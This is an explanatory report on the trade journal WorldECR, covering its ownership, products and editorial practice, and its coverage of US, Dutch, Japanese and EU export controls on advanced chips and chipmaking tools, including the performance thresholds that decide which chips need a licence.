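# WorldECR and its coverage of export controls on chips and AI

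## What is WorldECR, and who owns, writes and reads it?

WorldECR, short for World Export Controls Review, is a London trade journal and news service on export controls and sanctions. Tom Blass, a journalist, and Mark Cusick, a legal publisher, launched it in 2011. Dow Jones, the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal*, has owned it since December 2024. It is written for people who have to apply the rules, including lawyers, consultants, officials and compliance managers at manufacturers. People in the same jobs write many of its longer articles. Most of the journal is behind a paywall, but two issues from 2019 are free to read on other organisations' websites and give a fair picture of how Blass and Cusick put it together.

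### The rules it covers

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending certain goods, software or technology abroad, or to certain people, without government permission, called a licence. Export controls cover weapons, but much of the journal's subject matter is dual-use items, which are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced chips. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Sanctions are a related body of law that restricts dealings with particular countries, companies or people. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers many of the American ones.

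Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show controlled designs to a foreign colleague in the same building.

In November 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced semiconductors going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It applies to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a single foreign country. Chips going to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the government receives certain reports. An exporter therefore has to know what the chip is, where it is going and who ultimately owns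 the customer.

In June 2019, the delivery company FedEx went to court, arguing that it could not police the contents of millions of daily shipments. WorldECR covered the suit in a news article in issue 81 (2019). Ryan Fayhee, a partner at the law firm Hughes Hubbard, explained the problem to the journal by comparing two government lists. Companies can easily comply with OFAC's list of sanctioned parties by screening for the names and refusing the business. The Commerce Department's Entity List, to which the department had just added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, still allows some sales to a listed company if the American content of the goods falls below a threshold. To use that allowance safely, FedEx would have to know where the components inside each box came from.

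Companies in this position look for guidance, and the government may be giving them less of it. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writes that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

### Founders, company and sale

Both founders came from legal and business publishing. According to the biographies that WorldECR publishes, Blass had written for *The American Lawyer*, the International Bar Association, *The Banker* and the BBC, among others, and has written a travel book about the North Sea. Cusick had been managing editor of *Legal Business* and chief executive of Legalease, whose Legal 500 series is a directory of law firms. In the podcast *Tom Blass of WorldECR Magazine & Dow Jones*, Huneke and Carlson discussed with Blass how the two men had started the journal to help bridge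 a gap between law and geopolitics, and how they later realised they were creating a community.

D.C. Houghton Ltd published the journal. The last page of issue 76, from February 2019, gives the company's name and registration number (WorldECR, 2019), which match those in Endole's *D.C.Houghton Ltd*, a commercial copy of the entry in the UK company register. The company dates from 12 January 2011. Blass and Cusick were its two shareholders, and it had two employees in its last two accounting years. A publisher of that size needs outside help to fill ten issues a year on a technical subject.

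On 2 December 2024, WorldECR (2024) announced that it was now part of Dow Jones Risk & Compliance, the arm of Dow Jones that sells data and news to compliance departments. Dow Jones is a division of News Corp. Roush (2024), in *Dow Jones acquires WorldECR news service*, reported that the purchase was for "an undisclosed amount", and MediaPost's *Dow Jones Acquires WorldECR, Compliance Publisher* also gave no terms.

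According to its accounts, D.C. Houghton's cash rose by £1.65 million to £1.78 million in the year to 31 January 2025, which includes the date of the sale, and its net assets rose from under £10,000 to £1.36 million. The increases probably came from the sale, but they don't show the price, since the founders could have received part of it in other ways or at other times. In April 2025 the company went into voluntary liquidation with a declaration of solvency, a common way to wind up a company that is no longer needed. Endole still listed Blass and Cusick as the company's controllers in January 2026, so Dow Jones probably bought the publishing business and not the company itself.

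Neither founder left with the sale. A year later Blass was still the editor and Cusick the publisher.

### Products and prices

The core product is the journal, which subscribers receive by email as a PDF ten times a year. On a subscription page stored in June 2025, WorldECR offered four prices:

| | Journal only | Journal and searchable archive |
|---|---|---|
| One office | £419 (US$575) | £519 (US$715) |
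| Several offices | £619 (US$835) | £719 (US$975) |

A subscription covers employees of the subscribing organisation, so a multinational pays at most £719 for its whole compliance staff to read the journal. That is a small sum for a large company compared with the cost of an hour or two with a specialist lawyer, but it is a barrier for students and private researchers.

WorldECR's larger package, *Premium*, adds a weekday email of export control and sanctions news to the journal and its archive. Readers can filter the email by industry. *Premium* also includes CtrlAtlas, a database of national export control regimes that covers 25 jurisdictions. Users can look up which licences a country requires, which authority issues them, where to find the control lists and which local rules apply to goods in transit. WorldECR warns that the database is no substitute for local legal advice.

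WorldECR also has a sister publication, *Export Compliance Manager*, which covers the practical problems of running a compliance department. The business has published books too. Issue 76 has a full-page advertisement for *The CFIUS Book*, a £120 guide to the US government's reviews of foreign investment. Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin wrote it, one of them edited it, and WorldECR published it in English and Chinese.

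WorldECR also runs conferences, which it calls forums. London and Washington are the regular venues, and in 2025 there was a third in California. The law firm Hogan Lovells hosted the Washington meeting, according to the programme from WorldECR (2025), and the accounting firm KPMG hosted the one in Santa Clara, as WorldECR (2025) announced. Dow Jones provided its offices for the London meeting. The London programme from WorldECR (2025) lists fees, before tax, of £495 for delegates from industry, universities and government, and £995 for those from law and consulting firms. Advisers pay about double, presumably because the compliance managers who attend are possible clients.

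### Dow Jones Risk Journal and the fate of the separate title

On 31 March 2025 Dow Jones launched Dow Jones Risk Journal, a subscription news service for people who manage legal and political risk in companies. It has its own newsroom and also carries reporting from other Dow Jones titles, including WorldECR and *Export Compliance Manager*. Sciaudone, in *Dow Jones Risk Journal Launches Amid Completion of Additional Acquisitions*, described it as a dashboard with original work from ten journalists, covering 16 topics, at $800 a year. Export controls are one of its many subjects, along with money laundering and bribery. The service belongs to a division that grew 16% in 2024, to nearly $300 million by Sciaudone's account, so WorldECR is a very small part of that division.

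Risk Journal also takes articles from law firms, including three that would have suited WorldECR. In September 2025 it ran a piece from Gibson Dunn on export controls as a geopolitical tool, which the firm summarised in *Matt Axelrod, Justin duRivage, and Dharak Bhavsar Examine Export Controls* (2025). Griffin's *The New Battleground*, also in Risk Journal, discussed American components in missiles and drones that Ukraine had recovered from the battlefield. Griffin's firm, Miller & Chevalier, had supplied an article on enforcement to WorldECR in 2019. In February 2026 Risk Journal published *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026*, a survey of European policy by three lawyers at Covington & Burling (Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius, 2026).

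The evidence doesn't settle whether WorldECR still comes out as a separate title in late 2026. The journal certainly outlived the sale, since the consulting firm BRG (2025) advertised an article of its own on the cover of the April 2025 issue. In June 2025 the subscription page still offered ten issues a year. That November all three forums went ahead under the WorldECR name, and Blass signed the London programme as "Editor, WorldECR". These forums are among the last dated uses of the separate name. The journal may have continued behind the paywall, but it's equally possible that Dow Jones has merged it into Risk Journal.

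### How an issue is made

Both open issues begin with unsigned news under the heading "News and alerts", and longer signed articles by outside experts fill the second half. The employers named below come from the contributor list on each issue's last page.

| | Issue 76 (February 2019) | Issue 81 (July/August 2019) |
|---|---|---|
| News items on pages 2 to 6 | 10 | 5, plus a page advertising the forum |
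| Longer articles on the cover, from page 18 on | 5 | 5 |
| Listed contributors | 7 | 13 |
| From law firms or barristers' chambers | 6 | 8 |
| From Deloitte or KPMG | 0 | 4 |
| From government | 1 | 0 |
| From a university | 0 | 1 |

Eighteen of the 20 contributors worked for firms that sell advice. The other two were William LeoGrande, an academic at American University, and Betty Lee, an official at BIS, so the regulator's own staff occasionally write for the journal too. Issue 81 also came with a special report on US sanctions and enforcement, whose authors are not among the 13. They include lawyers from Debevoise & Plimpton, Winston & Strawn, and Miller & Chevalier.

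For news items, reporters tend to start from an official document and add a practitioner's view. When the Treasury lifted sanctions on the Russian aluminium company Rusal, issue 76 combined the department's press release with comments from Douglas Jacobson, a Washington lawyer who thought it "the right decision". A longer item in the same issue, on a US consultation about controls for emerging technologies including AI, was proper reporting and more than a digest of official notices. The government shutdown had kept nearly all of the 238 submissions from public view, so the reporter worked from privately circulated drafts, interviews with a lawyer and a nonproliferation specialist, and a Japanese trade-control body's submission.

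WorldECR also draws on a small group of specialists. In 2019 its editorial board had six members, all from law firms or consultancies. One was Michael Burton of Jacobson Burton Kelley, Jacobson's firm. Another was Richard Tauwhare, then at Dechert, and the lawyer in the story about emerging technologies was a Dechert partner. Issue 81 lists its two KPMG contributors as speakers at that year's forum. None of this shows that anyone slanted a story. With so few specialists in the subject, a reporter who wants informed comment will often call a board member's colleague.

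### Who reads it

WorldECR says its readers and contributors come from industry, government, academia and scientific research, law and consultancy. Roush also lists financial institutions among its subscribers. The number of subscribers is unknown, since neither the subscription page nor the reports of the sale include a circulation figure. Even that number would be a poor guide to readership, because one subscription can serve a whole company.

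The journal's website carries testimonials from readers at the aircraft maker Airbus, the telecoms company Ericsson, the engine maker Rolls-Royce, the geophysical company CGG, the freight company Expeditors and a smaller firm, MLM International. Magnus Nordeus, Ericsson's head of trade compliance, writes that the company has subscribed "since the start" and values the journal's depth. Warren Bayliss of Rolls-Royce, by contrast, likes the short articles, because a busy compliance officer has no time "to wade through long articles". Presumably Nordeus is thinking of the features and Bayliss of the news.

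These testimonials show that large exporters of controlled goods have used the journal, and that the people reading it there were in charge of compliance. WorldECR selected the testimonials itself, so they aren't evidence of what the average subscriber thinks. Two of the six people have also spoken at its forums.

### Independence and its limits

WorldECR says in its statement of values, "We are fully independent and never act on behalf of special interests", then adds that it respects "the expertise and interests of our contributors". Those interests are largely commercial. A lawyer who explains a new rule in the journal also shows potential clients that the rule is complicated and that the lawyer understands it, and the article ends with the firm's web address.

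Lawyers who write for WorldECR sometimes say that they advise clients on the subject. In the special report with issue 81, Cari Stinebower and Christopher Monahan of Winston & Strawn analysed new lawsuits over property that the Cuban government had seized, and ended by mentioning that they were "advising clients that might be the subject of this litigation". In another article in the report, Brian Fleming and Timothy O'Toole of Miller & Chevalier urged companies to fix any violation they discover, but added that whether to report it to the authorities is "often a far different and more complex question". That is sound advice from a defence lawyer, but a BIS enforcement officer would probably have put it differently.

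How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the article. The contributors have good reason to be accurate about what a rule requires, since their clients and competitors read the journal and a mistake under their own name would be embarrassing. Readers have less reason to rely on them about how dangerous a rule is for business, or whether it is good policy. The journal also includes other views. Issue 76 has an interview with Brad Brooks-Rubin of the Enough Project and The Sentry, two campaigning organisations, and the report in issue 81 on British arms sales to Saudi Arabia draws on notes from the barristers' chambers of the campaigners' lead counsel. Both issues carry a disclaimer that nothing in them is legal advice and that the opinions are not the publisher's.

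Dow Jones is a newer source of pressure. It sells compliance tools and data to the companies that read WorldECR, and demand for those products grows as the rules multiply. It also owns newspapers that report on the same subjects. Before Dow Jones bought WorldECR, issue 112 carried a statement that a *Wall Street Journal* article on exports to China "misleads". Without the full article, this shows only that the editors were willing to criticise the newspaper then. It is unclear whether they would do so now that the two publications share an owner.

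## What has it published on US controls on chips and chipmaking tools?

Since August 2022 the United States has issued a series of rules to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, out of China. WorldECR covered the first of these, which controlled chip-design software, in issue 112. It had probably been writing about the wider dispute for some time by then. *The China Question*, an undated WorldECR feature that the law firm Steptoe & Johnson reprinted, describes companies "caught in a minefield of US and international regulations" as Washington tried to slow China's technological progress.

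Headlines are the main public record of the coverage since then. WorldECR's *Journal Sales* page, where the journal sells back issues for £55 each, lists five to seven headlines for each issue from 109 to 118, and none for later issues. The page gives no dates, but counting forward from issue 81 (July/August 2019) at ten issues a year puts issue 112 in September 2022, issue 116 in February 2023 and issue 118 in April 2023. The headlines fit these dates. For example, one in issue 116 is about German Leopard tanks on their way to Ukraine, which Berlin agreed to send in late January 2023.

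### Chip-design software and the rules of October 2022

In August 2022 BIS introduced a licence requirement for software used to design chips with "gate-all-around" transistors. In these transistors, the gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side. The most advanced factories were just starting to use them, so the rule mattered more for future chips than for those already on sale.

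WorldECR's headline in issue 112 was "US targets semiconductor design software in effort to curtail China's influence". The headline is fair about the politics, but the rule's licence requirement covers many destinations besides China. BIS was carrying out a decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on dual-use items. The article itself may well have explained this.

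The rules of 7 October 2022 went much further. They required licences to send advanced chips to China, and to send chipmaking tools and other items to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. They also restricted what Americans could do, even with goods that US export law doesn't otherwise reach. A law-firm guide to the rules by Georgi, Hassoun and colleagues (2022) lists the factories concerned, which include any plant in China that makes logic chips with a non-planar design or at 16/14 nanometres or below, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. A US citizen working for a Japanese toolmaker could therefore need a licence to ship a Japanese machine to such a plant.

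None of the 18 headlines listed for issues 113 to 115, which date from October 2022 to the turn of the year, mentions these rules, the most important chip controls in years. Six name Russia or the annexations in Ukraine, and others are about sanctions more generally. WorldECR may still have covered the rules, because the lists are selections, which often leave out short news items. The cover of issue 81, for example, names only two of the five news items on its first pages. Issue 113 may also have gone to press too early to cover them, since its headlines are about the Western response to annexations that Russia had declared on 30 September. The rules could also have come up under another title, such as "On the horizon: Chilly relations with China – but no Cold War" in issue 115.

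An article the editors published in 2024 calls the rules "landmark", which is some evidence of how they saw them. Still, the lists suggest that Russia came first that autumn. Western governments were adding sanctions every few weeks, and these affected far more of the journal's readers than a rule about advanced chip factories did.

### US persons and outbound investment

WorldECR returned to the restrictions on Americans in issue 116, from February 2023, under the headline "Congress gives BIS new authorities to control US person activities". The headline probably refers to the defence authorisation act of December 2022. BIS could already restrict Americans' support for foreign military intelligence services, and the act extended this to foreign military, security or intelligence services in general. It gave BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling what people do, as opposed to what they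 ship.

Issue 117, from March 2023, has two relevant headlines. One is for a piece in which Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Obama, sets out "his vision for export controls". The other is for Goldstein's *The scope and coming expansion of US outbound investment controls*, which the law firm Akerman has posted on its website. Goldstein discusses which American rules already restrict investment abroad and what Congress might add. Investment is separate from exports, but the two are linked because an investor in a Chinese chip company can supply money and expertise without shipping anything that needs a licence.

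Goldstein says at the start of the article that the United States screens incoming foreign investment thoroughly but has only scattered controls on outgoing investment. Some of these controls restrict transfers of export-controlled items. Others prohibit investment in sanctioned countries and in companies that belong to what Washington calls the Chinese military-industrial complex. A third set allows the government to review transactions that might defeat the purpose of federal funding. A company planning a deal therefore has to check several unrelated bodies of law. Goldstein then discusses proposed legislation for a committee that would review a fairly broad range of outbound investments, and calls it a major shift in policy. Goldstein says both political parties wanted action but had not agreed on an approach.

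Later rules have overtaken much of this. President Biden signed an executive order on outbound investment in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules under it took effect in January 2025. They prohibit some American investments in Chinese companies working on chips, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. Congress put a version of the programme into law in December 2025. Goldstein was right that controls would expand, but the government did not set up a committee to approve deals one at a time. Investors have to work out for themselves whether a deal is prohibited. The article is still a useful record of the debate in early 2023, but it is not a reliable guide to whether an investment is legal today.

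### The performance tests of October 2023

On 17 October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced two rules that revised its 2022 rules. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with chips and supercomputers, and a companion rule dealt with chipmaking tools. The companion rule added more types of tool. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it also extended the licence requirements for exporting tools, which had applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

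The chip rule changed how BIS decides which chips count as advanced. The 2022 test set thresholds for computing power and for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia's A100 met both. Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing power but a slower connection, so it needed no licence.

BIS responded by dropping the connection test and relying on two other measures. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the area of silicon, as Rapa (2024) explains in *The Silicon Curtain*. The density measure prevents a manufacturer from avoiding the controls by selling several small, powerful chips instead of one large one.

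A data-centre chip is in the top category if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. A lower category includes chips with a performance of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. Scheetz, Shane and Coyle (2023), in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, said that this was the second large expansion of the controls in two years and that it might become a regular process.

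Nvidia designed around these limits too. Its H20 has a total processing performance of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, which puts it just outside both categories. In April 2025 BIS closed that gap with an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Such a letter takes effect without a published rule change, so other companies may learn of it only from the press or the recipient's statements to investors.

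The October 2023 rules came out about six months after issue 118, too late to be covered in the issues on the back-issue lists. The next public evidence of WorldECR's chip coverage is its published contents list for an autumn 2024 issue, which includes an article on the outlook for semiconductor controls "for the rest of 2024 and beyond".

Only the opening sentence of WorldECR's *Semiconductors export controls* (2024) is free to read. It says the article will identify trends that will affect the existing controls and "perhaps preview additional controls". It also refers to the second anniversary of the October 2022 rules as still to come, although the web version is dated 13 November 2024. The article must therefore have been written more than five weeks earlier, probably for the October issue. That is a long delay for a forecast, and BIS issued its next large package of controls 19 days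 after the web version appeared.

### December 2024 and the foreign direct product rule

The package of 2 December 2024 mainly targeted China's ability to make its own advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the package introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip), 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List and created two new foreign direct product rules.

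A foreign direct product rule extends American licence requirements to goods made in other countries. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Semiconductor Production* (2024), a foreign-made item can come under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The same applies if the plant that made it, or the plant's major equipment, is such a product. A machine with no American parts can therefore still be covered because of how its manufacturer designed or built it.

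That alone would cover a large share of the world's electronics, so each rule has a second condition that must also be met. Holland & Knight (2024) describes the two conditions as a "product scope", which defines the goods, and a scope for the destination, end use or end user.

Suppose a company in Malaysia makes an etching machine, uses American software to design it, and wants to sell it to a factory in China. The company needs a licence from Washington if the machine is a listed type, the American software brings it within the product scope, and the rules cover the destination. It would need one even though the machine will never enter the United States and no American company is involved in the sale.

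One of the two December 2024 rules applies this method to chipmaking tools going to Macau or to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It exempts tools from certain allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The other rule covers goods for companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, wherever the goods are going. The product scope is also wider than in earlier versions, because a machine can qualify if it contains a chip from a plant that uses American equipment. Nearly every chip factory uses such equipment, so almost any modern machine of a listed type will qualify.

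WorldECR's news story on the package, *China hits back as US adds 140 companies to Entity List* (2024), is free to read in full. It came out on 5 December, three days after the announcement. It explains both new foreign direct product rules in a sentence each and reports that nine of the new entries have the Footnote 5 mark. It also gives the technical limit for memory, a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and the BIS estimate that the changes would lead to about 200 more licence applications a year. Most usefully for a compliance manager, it reports that the changes took effect on 2 December but that companies had until the end of the month to comply with certain requirements related to the Entity List.

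More than a third of the story is about China's response. The day after the American announcement, China's commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use items to US military users. It also said that in principle it would not permit exports of gallium, germanium or antimony to the United States, and that it would hold people in any country responsible for passing such goods on. For a manufacturer that buys these materials, this part could matter more than the rest.

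The story also omits the 24 types of tool and three types of software, which were among the first things BIS announced, and the exemption for allied countries. A toolmaker would need these details. It quotes only the two governments, whereas the reporters in the 2019 issues usually asked a lawyer what a measure meant. It ends with links to the official texts, so it works best as an alert that directs readers to them.

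In May 2024, WorldECR had published a longer piece on China's own controls, *Key changes and updates to Chinese export controls* (Zhang, Soliman and colleagues, 2024). Only its first lines are free, but the writers' firm, Mayer Brown, had published a text with nearly the same title three months earlier. Mayer Brown (2024) reports that China had cut one of its control catalogues from 164 items to 134 while adding controls on laser radar, and warns that many older Chinese control lists remain in force. Non-subscribers can sometimes find the substance of a WorldECR article this way, though the journal's version may be more up to date.

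### January 2026: the H200 and China

Until January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send top-category chips to China under a presumption of denial, so applicants should have expected a refusal. A rule that took effect on 15 January changed this for some chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) says the bureau will now review applications for the Nvidia H200, the AMD MI325X and similar chips case by case if certain security requirements are met.

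To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026) adds that the chip must have been on commercial sale in the United States by 13 January 2026.

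The H200 shows how the figures work. It can carry out about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 gives a total processing performance of about 15,830. That is more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so the H200 has needed a licence for China ever since it came on the market. It still needs one. But 15,830 is below 21,000, and the chip's memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second is below 6,500, so BIS no longer starts from a presumption of denial. The same calculation for two other chips gives the following results:

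| Chip | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Licence needed for China? | Review before 15 January 2026 | Review since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,920 | 6,000 | Yes | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

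The MI325X qualifies by less than half a percent, so BIS probably chose 21,000 with that chip in mind. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, is far above both limits.

According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would also receive 25% of the proceeds from approved sales. The chips have to enter the United States for laboratory testing before they go to China, and a tariff applies on entry, so exporters have to deal with customs law as well as the licence.

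The change is controversial. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the argument over earlier approvals for the H20 and AMD's MI308. Some critics of the controls say they encourage China to develop its own chips, while some former officials object to negotiating over national security in return for trade concessions or revenue. WorldECR's public contents lists end well before 2026, so they don't show what it printed on this rule. It would be a natural place for lawyers to discuss practical questions, such as what evidence persuades BIS to approve a sale.

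### Subsidiaries and remote access

Two later measures dealt with Chinese companies' use of chips outside China. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) reported that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia without the necessary licences. These questions arose after the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set licence requirements for AI chips worldwide. BIS said the guidance only clarified requirements in force since 2023. If so, companies that read the 2025 announcement as permission to sell to such subsidiaries may already have broken the law.

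The interim rule of November 2026, which requires a licence for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, addresses a harder case, in which a Chinese company uses chips it doesn't own. The company can rent computing time from a data centre abroad and send its work over the internet, so no chip crosses the Chinese border. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule brings protections on remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments. The licence requirement lets BIS ask who will use a data centre before the chips arrive, while it can still refuse the licence.

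For companies that build or supply data centres in the five countries, this raises the question of how much a seller must find out about its customer's customers, the kind of question WorldECR's contributors have always written about. WorldECR may have published an article on it behind the paywall. But by November 2026 Dow Jones had owned the journal for nearly two years, and Dow Jones may have covered the rule in Risk Journal instead.

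## What has it published on European and allied controls?

American rules reach many foreign-made goods, but they work better when the countries that make those goods also have controls. WorldECR published a detailed proposal for such controls in issue 109 (May 2022). *COCOM's daughter?* (Wolf and Weinstein, 2022) calls for a new international group in which democracies with advanced technology industries would agree on export controls. Kevin Wolf is the former Commerce Department official who also appears in issue 117. Emily Weinstein was then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which hosts the full article. The copy on WorldECR's website is behind the paywall.

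### The case for a new regime

The United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Its successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Three similar groups, which specialists call regimes, deal with missiles, nuclear items, and chemical and biological weapons. The members of each regime agree on a list of items, which each country then controls under its own law.

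Wolf and Weinstein give two reasons why these four regimes are not enough. Russia belongs to three of them, which decide by consensus, so it can block any change to their lists and can't be expelled without its consent. The regimes' mandates are also too narrow, since they cover only weapons and the items used to make them. Wassenaar "will not be directed against any state or group of states" under its founding document, which makes it a poor place to agree on controls aimed at China.

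Allies had long told Washington that their laws let them control little beyond the regimes' lists. In early 2022, in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they changed those laws and restricted many other exports to Russia and Belarus. This seemed to offer an opportunity, but Wolf and Weinstein feared that the cooperation would fade unless governments made it permanent.

They proposed that the willing governments first sign a document recording the controls on Russia that they already had in common, then write a charter and agree on one new control to show that the system worked. The most likely candidate was a rule for goods not on any regime's list. An exporter would need a licence to send them to a country under an arms embargo if it knew, or its government had told it, that the buyer or the use was military. Several allies already had some version of this rule, so much of the work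 would be making the versions match.

Members would trade more easily with one another, and most American controls that reach abroad would no longer apply to exports from member countries. In return, each member would need laws that allow controls on particular countries, buyers and uses, and enough staff to run those controls. In 2022, most allies had such laws only for controls on Russia and Belarus.

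### Disagreement about the threat

The plan depends on members seeing the same danger, which was harder with China than with Russia. In January 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), which represents American chip companies, told the US government that many foreign partners did not share its concerns about certain countries. Wolf and Weinstein accept that few issues are as clear as an invasion. They leave open how members would distinguish a security measure from trade protection, which they call a critical and difficult question.

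The next month, WorldECR ran a follow-up by two Indian lawyers, which is free to read in full on the legal website Mondaq. In *New Directions And Departures Beyond 'Normal' Export Control And Sanctions*, Notani and Sandha (2022) agree that joint controls are perhaps the only meaningful kind. But states have to agree on the threat, and on whether export controls are the right response, before they can discuss technical limits. Emerging technologies often have no accepted technical standard to use as a limit. They also warn that uneven rules could lead manufacturers to move to countries where compliance costs less.

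Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, argue that COCOM's controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway. A new regime with a mandate as broad as the one Wolf and Weinstein want could run into the same problems.

Wolf continued to make the case in issue 117. Only the piece's headline, which begins "The alternatives are worse", is public, but Wolf (2023) used almost the same words in testimony to the US Senate on 28 February 2023, so the testimony is probably the best free guide to the piece. Wolf urged Congress to support a new regime that would control weapons-related items whose control Russia could block in the existing regimes, and other items that mattered because of China and Russia. Wolf did not want to abolish the four existing regimes, and in *Ten-year view*, a forecast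 for WorldECR two years earlier, Wolf (2021) had expected all four to still be operating in 2031.

### The Dutch and Japanese rules

Before that testimony, in late January 2023, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal on chipmaking tools without setting up a new regime. Their companies make most of the machines that an advanced chip factory needs. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace the missing American equipment by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

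The three governments did not publish the terms of the deal, and DutchNews.nl (2023) called the details "sketchy". That March, WorldECR published an article on the deal by the lawyer Junko Suetomi, *Japan, US, Netherlands Chip Restriction Details Still Under Wraps* (2023). Only the title is public, but it suggests that Suetomi didn't have the details either. Exporters couldn't check their products against terms they hadn't seen, so they had to wait for each country's own rules.

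Japan's export controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on 23 July 2023. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) reports that they added 23 categories of equipment to Japan's control list and did not single out any country. Eleven of the 23 are for depositing thin films of material on a chip, according to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*.

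The Dutch rules mainly cover lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced ones, made by the Dutch company ASML, use extreme ultraviolet light, and the government had restricted their sale since 2019. From 1 September 2023, exporters also needed a licence for the more advanced models of ASML's older type, which uses deep ultraviolet light.

In September 2024 the Netherlands extended the requirement to two more deep ultraviolet models, the 1970i and 1980i. Selling these to certain Chinese factories already required an American licence, because the United States claimed authority over such machines with any American content. The American rule exempts machines that are on the exporting country's own control list. Once the Dutch had listed the two models, ASML (2024) announced that it would apply to the Dutch government rather than the American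 one for licences.

This is close to the bargain that Wolf and Weinstein had proposed, in which allies adopt controls and Washington stops applying its own rules to their exports. *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of coercing other countries to preserve its "global hegemony". The Dutch minister, Reinette Klever, said the Netherlands had expanded its controls for security reasons (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to the controls.

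American politicians still think the allies do too little. In October 2025 the House of Representatives' select committee on China complained that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers supply Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not. A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would severely restrict China's access to advanced tools. Kroet (2026) reported in *US semiconductors bill risks harming ASML, Dutch trade minister says* that the minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, objected to the bill's reach outside the United States and its effect on ASML.

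Legal powers explain only part of the gap. In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) found that allies often lack an equivalent of the American Entity List or foreign direct product rules, but can generally put some controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools that no regime has listed. If so, the new laws that Wolf and Weinstein made a condition of membership would not be enough, because some governments that could go further have chosen not to.

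### How a Dutch control works under EU law

Under the European Union's Dual-Use Regulation, exporters need a licence from their national authorities to send most items on a common list, Annex I, outside the EU. The regulation also lets member states control additional items for reasons of public security. Kneppelhout explains that the Dutch did so in their 2023 order because the tools it covered were not in Annex I.

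A Dutch company that wants to sell one of these machines to a factory in China applies to Dutch Customs for a licence and names the buyer and the final destination. Customs can also ask for the contract and attach conditions to the licence (Mayer Brown, 2023). The company needs no licence to sell the same machine to a factory in Germany, because the Dutch rule exempts transfers within the EU (Baker McKenzie, 2023).

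If the German factory later wants to resell the machine to China and the machine is still not in Annex I, the German authorities can rely on the Dutch list to tell the factory that it needs a licence. JD Supra calls this a "transmissible" control, but it applies only if the German authorities decide to act.

Member states can therefore differ in what they control and whom they let buy it. The Dutch decision to work with Washington and Tokyo outside the EU framework "raised eyebrows", according to a commentary on Mondaq (2023). A common policy would prevent such differences, but Bora and Rueda (2025) report that the larger member states resist one.

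### The EU list of 2025

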